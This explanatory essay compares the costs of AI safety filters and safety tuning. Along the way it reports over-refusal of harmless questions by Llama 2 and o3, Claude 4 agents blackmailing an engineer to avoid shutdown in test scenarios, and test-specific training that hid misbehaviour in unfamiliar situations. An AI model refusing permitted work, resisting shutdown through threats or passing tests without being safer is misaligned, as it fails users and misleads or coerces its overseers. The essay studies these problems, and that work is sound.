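A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program. A model that refuses because of the word "kill" prevents no harm, and the programmer may cancel the subscription. The developer also pays to process the refused request. Over-refusal is an ongoing cost of every measure in the table, and developers easily underestimate it because customers rarely sue or call a newspaper over a needless refusal.

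Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 such questions and 200 unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright. It refused far fewer when the researchers removed its default safety instructions, which suggests that adding such instructions, though cheap, can make a model refuse harmless questions.

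OpenAI changed its training in 2025 partly to deal with this problem. It had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. In a failure described by Yuan and colleagues, someone asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3 model treated this as an engineering problem and gave detailed figures. It refused when the request instead began by asking how to light the charge at a distance. Both versions asked for the same information, so o3's decision depended on the wording of the request rather than the danger of the answer.

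GPT-5 learned to give what OpenAI calls safe completions. It answers as fully as the policy allows, which may mean general guidance without the dangerous details. To the fireworks question, it declined to give figures, pointed to safety standards and licensed technicians, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. The reward during reinforcement learning was a product of two scores, each between 0 and 1:

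reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full set of wiring instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the guidance. OpenAI also loosened its rules on illegal activity, so the model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work, as long as the answer wouldn't make a theft materially easier.

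The human reviewers compared two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in the type of safety training. The second was o3 and GPT-5, which differed in many other ways.

| Judged by human reviewers | Same model, refusal training | Same model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which it was the more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

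The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But in the controlled pair, safe completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. All the prompts concerned sensitive subjects, so the study doesn't measure how often either model refuses a harmless request in ordinary use.

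The reviewers found the retrained model more helpful and no less safe, which is the best evidence here that tuning can do something a filter can't. It means that much of the lost usefulness had come from the way OpenAI scored answers and wasn't necessary for safety. The result is weaker evidence for paying human raters, because models did most of the scoring.

### How well the training carries over

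Tuning is cost-effective only if its effects extend to situations that weren't in the training examples, because no company can pay for an example of everything. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic where the effects didn't extend far enough. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude 4 models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harm had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but didn't prepare the model to act on its own.

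The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it faced a temptation similar to the one in the test and didn't give in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. When the example answers also explained why the model was declining, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

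A different kind of example, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, required far less data. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also behaved better on a broader set of checks. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

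Training a model on near-copies of a test can even do harm by making the test useless as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that paid for those examples and looked only at the test score would overestimate how much safer they had made its model.

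In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before the usual tuning. Two models with identical tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

These results cast some doubt on the view that companies buy raters' time because it is the cheapest protection. Claude wrote the examples that worked best, and a few good explanations worked better than many correct choices. People contributed the constitution and the idea for the experiment, which is very different from paying raters for a few hundred thousand votes. However, most of the study's experiments used two of Anthropic's smaller models, and the tests covered only a handful of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say the methods add to good reinforcement learning and can't replace it.

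Anthropic's later view is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that carry over better than the usual ones but didn't show that they always do. Lindsey's team is now working on ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. If developers can't rely on training in new situations, they have to keep paying for monitoring and filters however much they spend on feedback.

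### One harm at two prices

The choice between a filter and further tuning depends on how much legitimate use each would prevent. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot handles 100 million requests a month and produces 10,000 harmful outputs, and either measure would stop half of those outputs.

The filter costs $20,000 a month to run and wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests, or 200,000 a month. It therefore stops 40 harmless requests for every harmful output it prevents. Further tuning costs $1.2 million for a model that stays on sale for a year, or $100,000 a month, and adds only 20,000 wrongful refusals. If v is what the company loses on each harmless request it turns away, the monthly costs are:

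filter: $20,000 + 200,000v

tuning: $100,000 + 20,000v

| Loss per wrongly refused request (v) | Filter, per month | Tuning, per month |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $40,000 | $102,000 |
| $1.00 | $220,000 | $120,000 |

Tuning and the filter cost the same when v is about 44 cents. The filter is cheaper for a free chatbot that earns a fraction of a cent per answer, while tuning is cheaper for a company selling advice to law firms. If the developer replaces its model after six months instead of a year, tuning costs twice as much per month and is worthwhile only if v is at least $1. With ten times as many requests, tuning is cheaper whatever v is, because the filter's cost grows with the number of requests and tuning's fixed cost does not.

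A company that already has the filter gets less from tuning. If the two measures work independently, tuning prevents half of the remaining 5,000 harmful outputs, so preventing each one costs twice as much as it would without the filter. The cost is higher still if both measures tend to stop the same easy cases.

The experiments described above don't provide real values for this calculation. OpenAI compared two kinds of safety training, Moonshot compared a model with and without certain data, and Anthropic compared sets of training examples. None of them compared a filter with further tuning at the same level of harm, and none reported the full cost of either. A proper comparison would start with one model and one type of harm, adjust each measure until it prevented the same number of harmful outputs, and then count the money spent and the legitimate requests lost. It would need to include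 disguised requests and unfamiliar situations, which could change the rankings. It would also have to separate human labels from AI labels within the tuning budget, because finding that tuning is cheapest wouldn't show that human feedback is.
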